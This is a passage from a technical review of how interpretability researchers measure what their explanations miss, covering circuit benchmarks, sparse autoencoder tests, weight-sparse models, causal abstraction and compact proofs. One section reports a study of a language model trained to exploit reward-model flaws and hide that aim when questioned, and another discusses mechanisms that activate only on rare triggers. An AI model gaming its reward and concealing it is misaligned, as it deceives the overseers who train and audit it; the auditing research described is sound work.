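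f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, N is the intact model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

Since a method can usually improve f by making its circuits larger, the benchmark tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, the two main scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

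CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, so leaving out components that hinder the task raises the score. In the circuit–model distance (CMD), any departure from the model's performance counts as an error, and the best value is 0. A circuit at 114 per cent of the model's performance therefore adds to CPR but counts as an error of 0.14 in CMD. This makes CMD the better measure for understanding how the model works, including the components that hinder it.

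A version of edge attribution patching performed best on average. It estimates the effect of replacing each connection's signal by using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 for the four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. On the hardest science questions, its CMD was 0.22 with Llama.

Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always work better than estimating it. The exact method had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task but 0.49 for another small model, Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples with the exact method because it is slow. The method also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. For example, removing either the main heads or their backups alone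 has little effect, so testing them separately could miss the effect of removing both.

A method can have a low CMD and still fail on small circuits, which are the ones people have some chance of understanding. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the connections make up only a hundredth of the range of k, so a method could recover nothing at those sizes and its CMD would rise by only about 0.01. Neither score tests completeness, because neither compares the circuit and the model after removing the same parts from both.

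Another part of the benchmark, which is more like causal scrubbing, tests whether researchers can find the steps of a proposed algorithm inside a model. When adding 17 and 25, for example, a person carries a one. Researchers can replace the activations that supposedly represent this step with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. In Llama, a method that used the proposed algorithm to learn where the step is represented produced the predicted answer 65 per cent of the time at its best layer. The figure was 58 per cent when selecting from individual neurons and 55 per cent when selecting from sparse autoencoder features. Across the benchmark's tasks, sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

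Researchers competed on the benchmark at a workshop in November 2025, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites entries that combined several methods or selected connections more carefully. Some newer work relies less on a single score. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates each circuit in six ways, one of which is to check whether researchers would find the same circuit from a different sample of data.

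### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

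The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark that opened the string and copies its type to the end. In another circuit, which counts nested brackets, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and cause errors. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score alone, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake that the full model then made.

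The team found that keeping only each circuit preserved performance, so the circuit was sufficient for the task. Deleting it from the full model severely damaged performance, so it was also necessary. *MechRL* (2026) uses a similar test of necessity and adds a comparison with random circuits of the same size to check that the particular connections matter.

Even a circuit that passes both tests can be incomplete. Suppose two components, A and B, can each work out the answer, and both send it to the output through a third component, S. The circuit made of A and S is sufficient. It is also necessary, because deleting it removes S and nothing can then reach the output. But it is incomplete because it leaves out B. The completeness test would reveal this, since removing A from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail while the model still works. Such redundancy may be less common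 in weight-sparse models, where each connection counts toward a limit, but the two tests cannot rule it out.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence in their circuits would ultimately need some form of causal scrubbing. The circuits also connect to the rest of the model. For example, the main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights in such models are interpretable one at a time, but notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

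For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce interpretable versions of the most advanced models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. These results are preliminary, and any error in the translation adds to the unexplained residue.

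### What an ablation percentage measures

A score of 87 per cent means that the parts researchers kept reproduce 87 per cent of one output measure, averaged over a set of inputs, when everything else is replaced with other values. Researchers choose the measure, the inputs and the replacement values, so the share of the mechanism they have found may be different.

The contributions of different parts of a model need not add up. In a model with a main head and a backup, removing either head alone doesn't affect performance on the task, but removing both makes the model fail at it. The main head's share of the mechanism is therefore zero if we remove it first and 100 per cent if we remove it after the backup, so no single percentage describes how much of the model someone understands by knowing about the main head.

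This is a problem for the graded view if it measures coverage by faithfulness. Someone who knows about all 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit knows more about GPT-2 small than someone who knows about only 13 of them, but the smaller circuit has the better faithfulness score.

Completeness tests give more direct evidence about the unexplained part of the network. A single subset with a large incompleteness score shows that a circuit doesn't behave like the model, but small scores are evidence only about the subsets and inputs tested. The indirect-object circuit looked complete until its discoverers searched for subsets that would make it fail.

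## Tests on models whose mechanisms are known in advance

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model, so nobody can check a coverage score against what the explanation missed. Researchers therefore also test their methods where they know at least part of the answer. They generate activations from features they chose themselves, study models that play board games, list every possible explanation of a tiny network, or train a secret objective into a language model and ask other people to find it.

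### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these features at random strengths, so the linear representation hypothesis held exactly. The SAEs' settings matched these numbers, with 3,200 features of which about 20 could be active at a time.

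The team compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps the 20 largest coefficients for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch, so an activation can have more or fewer than 20. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so its earliest features must reconstruct activations reasonably well without the rest.

The researchers measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest SAE direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK had a direction with a similarity above 0.8 (within about 37 degrees) for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

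In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about 6 per cent of the time, and the rarest about 3 times in a million.

| SAE design | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 71% | 7–9% |

The variance explained gave no hint that one design had found several times as many features as the others.

Wrong features can give a perfect reconstruction. Suppose the true features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active at strength 1.4, so the activation is (1.4, 1.4). A dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rebuilds it exactly, with both features at strength 1, and so uses no more features than the true explanation. An activation with only one true feature, such as (1, 0), would reveal the mistake, because rebuilding it from this dictionary requires a negative coefficient,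 which SAEs do not allow. But such activations are rare when about 20 features are active at once.

TopK almost solved the easier version, so the task was not impossible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. They do not expect the advantage to carry over to language models, where TopK behaved much like the other designs in their later tests.

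The SAEs recovered mostly the common features, which account for most feature activity. Feature frequencies in the realistic version were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. Recovering 8 per cent of the features is therefore less of a failure than it sounds for someone who wants to describe typical activations, but it would be a serious failure for someone looking for a behaviour that the model shows once in 100,000 texts.

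### SynthSAEBench

The features in this experiment were independent of one another, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 features because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the models themselves.

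The benchmark measures both whether an SAE's directions are right and whether its features activate at the right times. For directions, it pairs SAE features with true ones and averages the cosine similarity. For timing it uses the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of a feature's activations that are correct, and the recall R is the share of the true feature's occurrences that it catches.

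The SAEs that explained the most variance used matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, but they recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovery but poor at reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A researcher who saw only the reconstruction score would have thought the explanation was improving.

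No SAE had an F1 score above about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.97, so the information was in the activations. The SAEs failed even though every feature was a direction, so their problems on language models can't all be due to a wrong assumption about what features are.

The exact recovery rates are less certain because they vary with the measure and probably with the training settings. Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's original study, with a best score of 0.78. When Korznikov and colleagues tried their four designs on the same benchmark, it came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 to 0.38. Differences in averaging may explain part of the gap. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over the true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over matched pairs, which leaves out most of the features that don't fit in a small dictionary.

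*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested Goodfire's blocks of directions on planted concepts. When the concepts were independent, an SAE did fairly well if its features were sorted into groups after training. When the concepts were correlated, the SAE became less accurate, but the block method did not. The study also trained the block method ten times from different random starting points. For each concept, at least one run captured it in a single block, though a given run could still split some concepts up.

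SAEs can do better on SynthSAEBench than they first did. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a member of the benchmark's team had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, redesign the SAEs with occasional guidance. The redesign raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes, and raised the similarity of the directions from 0.78 to 0.84. The researcher estimated that a dictionary of this size could reach a similarity of only about 0.87 even if its features activated perfectly.

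Claude could compare each attempt with the true features, which nobody can do for a real language model. The researcher suspects that some of the gains are specific to this one artificial model, and early tests on language models gave mixed results. One change lets the SAE correct its first selection of features. Too many corrections increased the variance explained but made the features worse.

The new SAE also shows that a feature can activate at the right times and still have the wrong direction. A researcher could label such a feature correctly and use it to detect a concept. Deleting its direction from the activations would be riskier, because it would leave part of the concept behind and remove parts of other features.

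### Checking other scores against known features

Since variance explained is unreliable, researchers usually also report other scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the planted features to check three of these scores. He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations and tested whether those that recovered the features better also got better scores.

Sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few SAE features, tracked the accuracy of the directions fairly well, with a rank correlation as high as 0.87. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart. On tasks with a single planted feature, a probe using 16 features reached more than 99 per cent accuracy for almost every SAE, although the average similarity of the SAEs' directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

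Another score measures whether researchers can use an SAE to remove a bias. They train a probe on biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is male, then ablate the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin included an artificial SAE with exactly the right directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. When he ablated ten features, the usual number, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the artificial one. When he ablated 500, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.64.

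The third score measures whether ablating a few features damages the probe for one class without affecting the probes for related classes. At the usual setting, the score was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the directions.

Chanin also tested how consistently the scores rank SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction error was the most consistent and separated the SAEs most clearly, but it can improve while recovery gets worse. When the SAEs differed only slightly, many of the other scores ranked a different one first depending on the random seed used in training. The comparison with planted features could not include automatic label scores, because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe.

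### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues had tested label scores by randomising the language model. Korznikov and colleagues kept the real model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They froze either the decoder directions or the encoder weights, which determine when each feature activates, at random values. In a less restrictive version, the decoder directions could rotate up to 37 degrees from where they started.

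The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses a single feature. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
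| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose directions stayed close to their random starting values had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But it almost certainly did not contain the model's own features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of its 73,728 starting directions lies within 37 degrees of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

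In statistical tests across several layers and models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random versions in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better for probing in 21 of 30 and for editing in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the random versions "match" fully trained SAEs. Still, an SAE can get much of each score without finding the right directions.

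Good label and probing scores are also less surprising when only the directions are random. The encoder can still learn when each feature should activate, and these two scores depend only on that. The editing test does use the directions, but it can change many features at once, so many wrong directions may add up to the right change. Even with random encoder weights, roughly 30 per cent of the features tested had label scores above 0.7. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a recognisable pattern by chance.

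### Chess and Othello

Artificial activations do not come from a trained network. An earlier study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello, as a compromise between artificial data and ordinary language. Both were trained only on lists of moves, not on board positions. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time.

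Linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations, so a good SAE should have features for those positions. The moves determine the correct board. For chess, there are 768 board properties to look for, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, such as a white knight on f3. The researchers also listed strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

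They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and measured them in two ways. *Coverage* is the best F1 score that any feature achieves for each property, averaged over all the properties. *Board reconstruction* finds the features that are at least 95 per cent precise for some property in 1,000 games, then uses them together to predict the boards in another 1,000 games.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose four features each activate on a different quarter of the positions with a white knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 score of 0.4, so the coverage for this property is also 0.4. Together the four features identify the knight every time, so board reconstruction is perfect for this property. An SAE can preserve everything about the board without having one feature for each fact about it. Whether this counts as a failure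 depends on whether the goal is to recover the position or to learn how the network represents it.

The best SAEs captured much of the board state but did worse than linear probes. This is weaker evidence of missed features than the planted tests give, because the researchers knew the board state but not how the models represent it. A model could represent "an attacked knight" without having a separate feature for each square. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both measures depend on what researchers expect to find. A feature for a useful idea that no chess player has named would not raise the score on either measure.

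### More than one correct explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questioned the assumption in the tests so far that there is one right answer. It used networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

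An invented network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(a − b)

h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

The output is ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄), and the network answers "different" if this is above ¼. The first two neurons work by counting, since h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The other two check whether one input is larger than the other. If we set h₃ and h₄ to zero, the output is ½ when the inputs differ and 0 when they don't, so every answer is still right. The same is true if we remove h₁ and h₂ instead. Each pair is therefore a circuit that makes no errors, but the two circuits use different methods.

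Finding only the counting circuit would give a perfect faithfulness score. But the network could still do the task with that circuit deleted, as GPT-2 small can without its name movers, and the completeness test would show this.

That test cannot settle disagreements about interpretation. For example, h₃ is active when a is 1 and b is 0. One person might say it detects "a without b", while another might treat zero as the signal and say it detects when "if a, then b" holds. Both descriptions predict the same value for every input and the same effect for every change to the neuron, so either can be used. Multiple explanations are a problem only when they lead to different predictions about cases that matter.

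Large dictionaries have a similar problem. Chanin cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features. If two such SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, reconstruction quality is no reason to prefer one list of features to the other. Features that appear in both are more likely to belong to the network, although two SAEs can also make the same mistake, as they do with absorption.

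### Splitting the weights

Another approach divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced, writes the weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The components are trained to add up to the original weights and to be individually simple, with most of them unnecessary for any one input. Ideally, each component is one mechanism. If the sum is exact, the components cover all the weights by design, but they could still divide the weights in the wrong places.

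Suppose a layer has two inputs and passes both on unchanged. Its weights form the identity matrix, which can be split in these two ways, among others:

| | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 1) |
| Split B | (½, ½; ½, ½) | (½, −½; −½, ½) |

The semicolons separate the rows of each matrix. Both splits add up exactly to the original weights, and their components are equally simple. If the network only receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), split A is better because it needs only one component for each input, while split B needs both. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), split B is better for the same reason. The right way to divide the weights therefore depends on the data, and checking that the components add up to the original weights does not help us choose.

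In the original experiments, the researchers knew which mechanisms a small network should contain. They report that they often had to tune the method extensively before it found the correct solution, though this was less of a problem in their larger toy models. With a real language model, they would not know when to stop tuning. The method also uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and this estimate can be badly wrong when the gradients are small.

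Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed stochastic parameter decomposition, which removes random amounts of the components during training instead of relying on gradients. It needed less tuning and recovered the known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. These networks were still tiny compared with a commercial language model. Even with a correct split, researchers would still have to work out what each component does, so some of the residue would be components that nobody can label.

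### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a planted mechanism in a much larger model. They trained a language model on documents that described supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Its answers did not reveal this aim when people asked about it.

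Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used SAEs, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

Like the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, this counts against the strongest form of the threshold view, because SAEs that left much of the model unexplained still helped people find something important. The result is less informative about how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which described the flaws in plain language. A model that developed a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

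One model with one planted objective also can't show how often these methods would miss something. Researchers would need many models with different hidden objectives to estimate that, and some with none to count false alarms. The teams also knew the exercise was about hidden objectives, which may have made them search longer than an ordinary auditor would.

The audit's success is compatible with the poor recovery of planted features. Suppose an SAE has an 8 per cent chance of recovering any given feature. If a hidden objective involves 30 features, and the chances are independent, the probability of recovering at least one is

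1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

A single clue may be enough for an auditor who can follow it up in other ways. If the objective involves only one feature, the probability is 8 per cent. The chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, because SAEs tend to miss rare features. An objective that affects many ordinary conversations is therefore much easier to find than one that stays inactive until a rare trigger, even if the SAE's coverage score is the same.

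## What mathematics can guarantee about the unexplained part

A mechanism that stays inactive until a rare trigger has almost no effect on an average. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token (the nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and ablation raises this to 11.0. An explanation of the model omits a mechanism that is active on one token in a million. Without the mechanism, the loss on that token is 10 nats higher, so the model gives the right token about 1/22,000 of its usual probability. The average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. Loss recovered, which runs from 0 at full ablation to 1 for the intact model, is then

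(11.0 − 3.00001) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 99.999875 per cent

If an unexplained mechanism activates on one token in a million, a test on a million random tokens has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, since (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37. A test needs about 3 million tokens to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. A model that processes a billion tokens will use the mechanism about 1,000 times, and anyone who knows the trigger can set it off at will.

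Testing can put an upper limit on how often such failures happen. If researchers check n random tokens and find no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that failures affect fewer than about 3/n of all tokens. This limit applies only to text like the text they tested, and it doesn't restrict how bad each failure can be. On the threshold view, researchers need to rule out a decisive omission, which requires a limit on the worst case.

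### Average and maximum error in causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Geiger and colleagues point out that exact abstraction either holds or doesn't. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) shows how to define degrees of abstraction.

Their running example is El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many locations, while the simple one has a single variable for the wind and another for the temperature. To compare the models, researchers imagine changing the winds and then work out the result in two ways. They can run the detailed model with the new winds and summarise the temperatures it gives, or they can summarise the new winds and run the simple model. The distance between the two results is the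 error for that change:

error(i, u) = distance between τ(L(i, u)) and H(i′, u′)

Here L is the detailed model, H is the simple one, i is the intervention, and u stands for the background conditions. The map τ summarises the detailed model's state, and i′ and u′ are the simple model's versions of i and u. For a neural network, L would be the network, H a proposed algorithm, and u the input.

In the strictest version, H is an approximate abstraction of L to within α if the error is at most α for every allowed intervention and every set of conditions. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages the error over conditions but still uses the worst intervention, and another that gives the probability that the error is at least β.

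An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. The detailed model adds two whole numbers. The simple model works only in tens, so it rounds both numbers down before adding them. For 12 + 25, the detailed model gives 37, which rounds down to 30, and the simple model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simple model still gives 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and zero otherwise. If all last digits are equally common, the error is 10 for 45 pairs in 100. In the last column of the table, pairs with this error are very rare.

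| Measure | All last digits equally common | Carrying needed once in a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.5 | 0.00001 |
| Probability of an error of 10 | 45% | 0.0001% |
| Largest error | 10 | 10 |

The simple model never carries the one, and when carrying becomes rare, only its largest error stays the same. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose the statistic, and they show that interchange intervention accuracy is a special case that uses an average. This accuracy is the share of activation swaps after which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output, so it can be high even when the algorithm omits a rare mechanism, as can loss recovered.

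Researchers can average over interventions as well as inputs. For example, there are many ways to set a room's average temperature to 70°F, including superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues let researchers weight these by how likely they are, so the strange ones, which a heater with a fan will almost never produce, count for little. Ignoring them seems reasonable for a heater or a climate model, but less so for a language model, because people deliberately search for strange inputs that make it misbehave.

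The error also depends on how researchers measure distance. Beckers and colleagues say this choice depends on the application, so a researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of zero. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that this requires people to decide in advance how important each high-level variable is. They propose a measure based on information theory for cases where nobody knows what the simple model will be used for. For a safety question, choosing the distance for a specific purpose can be an advantage, because researchers have to state which differences in output would matter.

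A small maximum error would satisfy someone who holds the threshold view, provided the allowed interventions and inputs covered everything of concern. But the definition does not include a method for finding the maximum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all.

### Compact proofs

Mathematicians can prove a claim about a huge number of cases without checking each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used an explanation of a model to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain value.

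They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

Each model's attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 20, 21, 22 and 23, about 71 per cent of the attention goes to 23.

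Each proof has two parts. One is a theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this kind, never outputs a number above the model's true accuracy. The other is a record of running that program on one model. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the computation in the record. They judge a proof by its length and by how close the proven accuracy is to the true one. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is very long. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work. An explanation is valuable if it permits a short proof with a bound close to the true accuracy.

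For example, the attention head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model closer to a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. Take the input 5, 30, 12, 9. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must get this right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right, such as 5, 30, 5, 9 and 12, 30, 12, 9. Each simpler input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, so the program needs to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also saves work by assuming the worst-case order of the numbers.

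Gross and colleagues call this kind of assumption pessimal ablation. They suppose that the unexplained part takes whatever value would do the most damage, whereas an ordinary ablation gives it a neutral value. If the model still gives the right answer in this worst case, the unexplained part cannot change that answer.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
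| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use cruder limits on small errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

The saving in computation grows as inputs get longer. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than anyone could perform. The three-number method proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

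The proofs are a much stricter test than ordinary ablation. According to the explanation, the order of the numbers hardly matters to the attention head. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention that depends on order to zero, accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, so the omission looks harmless. But the shorter proofs, which rely on more of the explanation, guarantee an accuracy of only about 70 per cent. Running the models on every input shows that they do not fail on the other 30 per cent. The gap comes from assuming the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

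Proven accuracy alone does not measure how well someone understands the model. Across different kinds of proof, those that used more of the explanation had weaker bounds, because they also simplified the model more. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. Gross and colleagues also count the values a proof has to look up instead of explaining. They call this count the proof's unexplained dimensionality, and it measures what remains unexplained without averaging over any text. It falls from about a billion when they run every input to about 16,000 for the three-number proof.

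A weak bound can also come from a clumsy proof. Suppose one component contributes y to the output and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but a proof that adds the lowest value of each gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by first moving the average of one component into the other, which raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation. A weak bound therefore does not show that researchers have misunderstood the model, though a better one does show that they know enough to rule something out.

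Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take account of many of the qualities of a good scientific explanation. They matter to the dispute over partial transparency mainly because an incomplete explanation can give certainty about some inputs. The program's total is the number of inputs on which the model is provably right, and nothing in the unexplained part can change the answer on those inputs. This is a stronger reply to the threshold view than any coverage score, because it rules out a decisive omission without explaining everything.

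The remaining inputs have no such guarantee. With a proven accuracy of 95.3 per cent, the model could still give wrong answers on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. To rule out a failure on one input in a million, the bound would have to exceed 99.9999 per cent. The method also needs an exact definition of the right answer. The largest of four numbers can be defined exactly, but nobody has written a formal definition of deception that a program could check against a model's weights.

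### How small errors add up

Even in these tiny models, some errors were hard to bound because they had no apparent structure. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attention between numbers depends on the product of four matrices. One pattern, which gives larger numbers more attention, accounts for more than 99.98 per cent of the product's squared size. The researchers separated out this pattern and the next strongest ones, then examined what remained.

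The leftover is harmless because it changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by less than 1.85, while the scores of neighbouring numbers, such as 22 and 23, differ by about 7. But the researchers found the 1.85 limit by multiplying out all four matrices, which they wanted the proof to avoid. Their other methods gave looser limits. The last column compares each limit with the difference between neighbouring numbers' scores.

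| How they limited the leftover | Limit | Steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Limit each row's differences, after removing more patterns | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Find how far the whole leftover can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find this for each matrix and multiply the results | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | about 390 |

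There are only 63 steps between 0 and 63, so an error of 390 steps could reverse any comparison. Someone who knew only this upper limit on the error could prove nothing about which number gets the most attention, even though the real error is too small to matter.

The same thing happens when people add up many small errors. Suppose each of 10,000 errors is either 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. Most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 1 in either direction. If they all had the same sign, it would be 100. A proof that the total is less than 100 has to show why the errors can't all have the same sign. If the errors are like random noise, there may be no proof shorter than the full list of errors.

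Gross and colleagues suspect that this will be a problem for many networks. Their models had one layer, while large language models have dozens and include MLPs as well as attention heads. In the worst case, the errors can grow with each additional layer. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for larger models, and argue that this largely depends on whether researchers can understand those models well enough.

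### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

One way around the problem is to ask for a good estimate instead of a proof. Gross and colleagues suggest this for future work, citing *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs. The paper proposes treating quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation between them. With the 10,000 errors, one would estimate a total of about 1 in either direction, and revise this upwards if somebody showed that the errors tend to have the same sign. ARC calls an explanation that supports such estimates a heuristic explanation, which, unlike a proof, can turn out to be wrong.

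ARC also needed a way to tell whether a heuristic explanation is good enough, and in 2024 its researcher Jacob Hilton described one called surprise accounting. If an explanation gives an event a probability p, the event carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The score adds two amounts:

total surprise = bits needed for the explanation + surprise that remains in the behaviour

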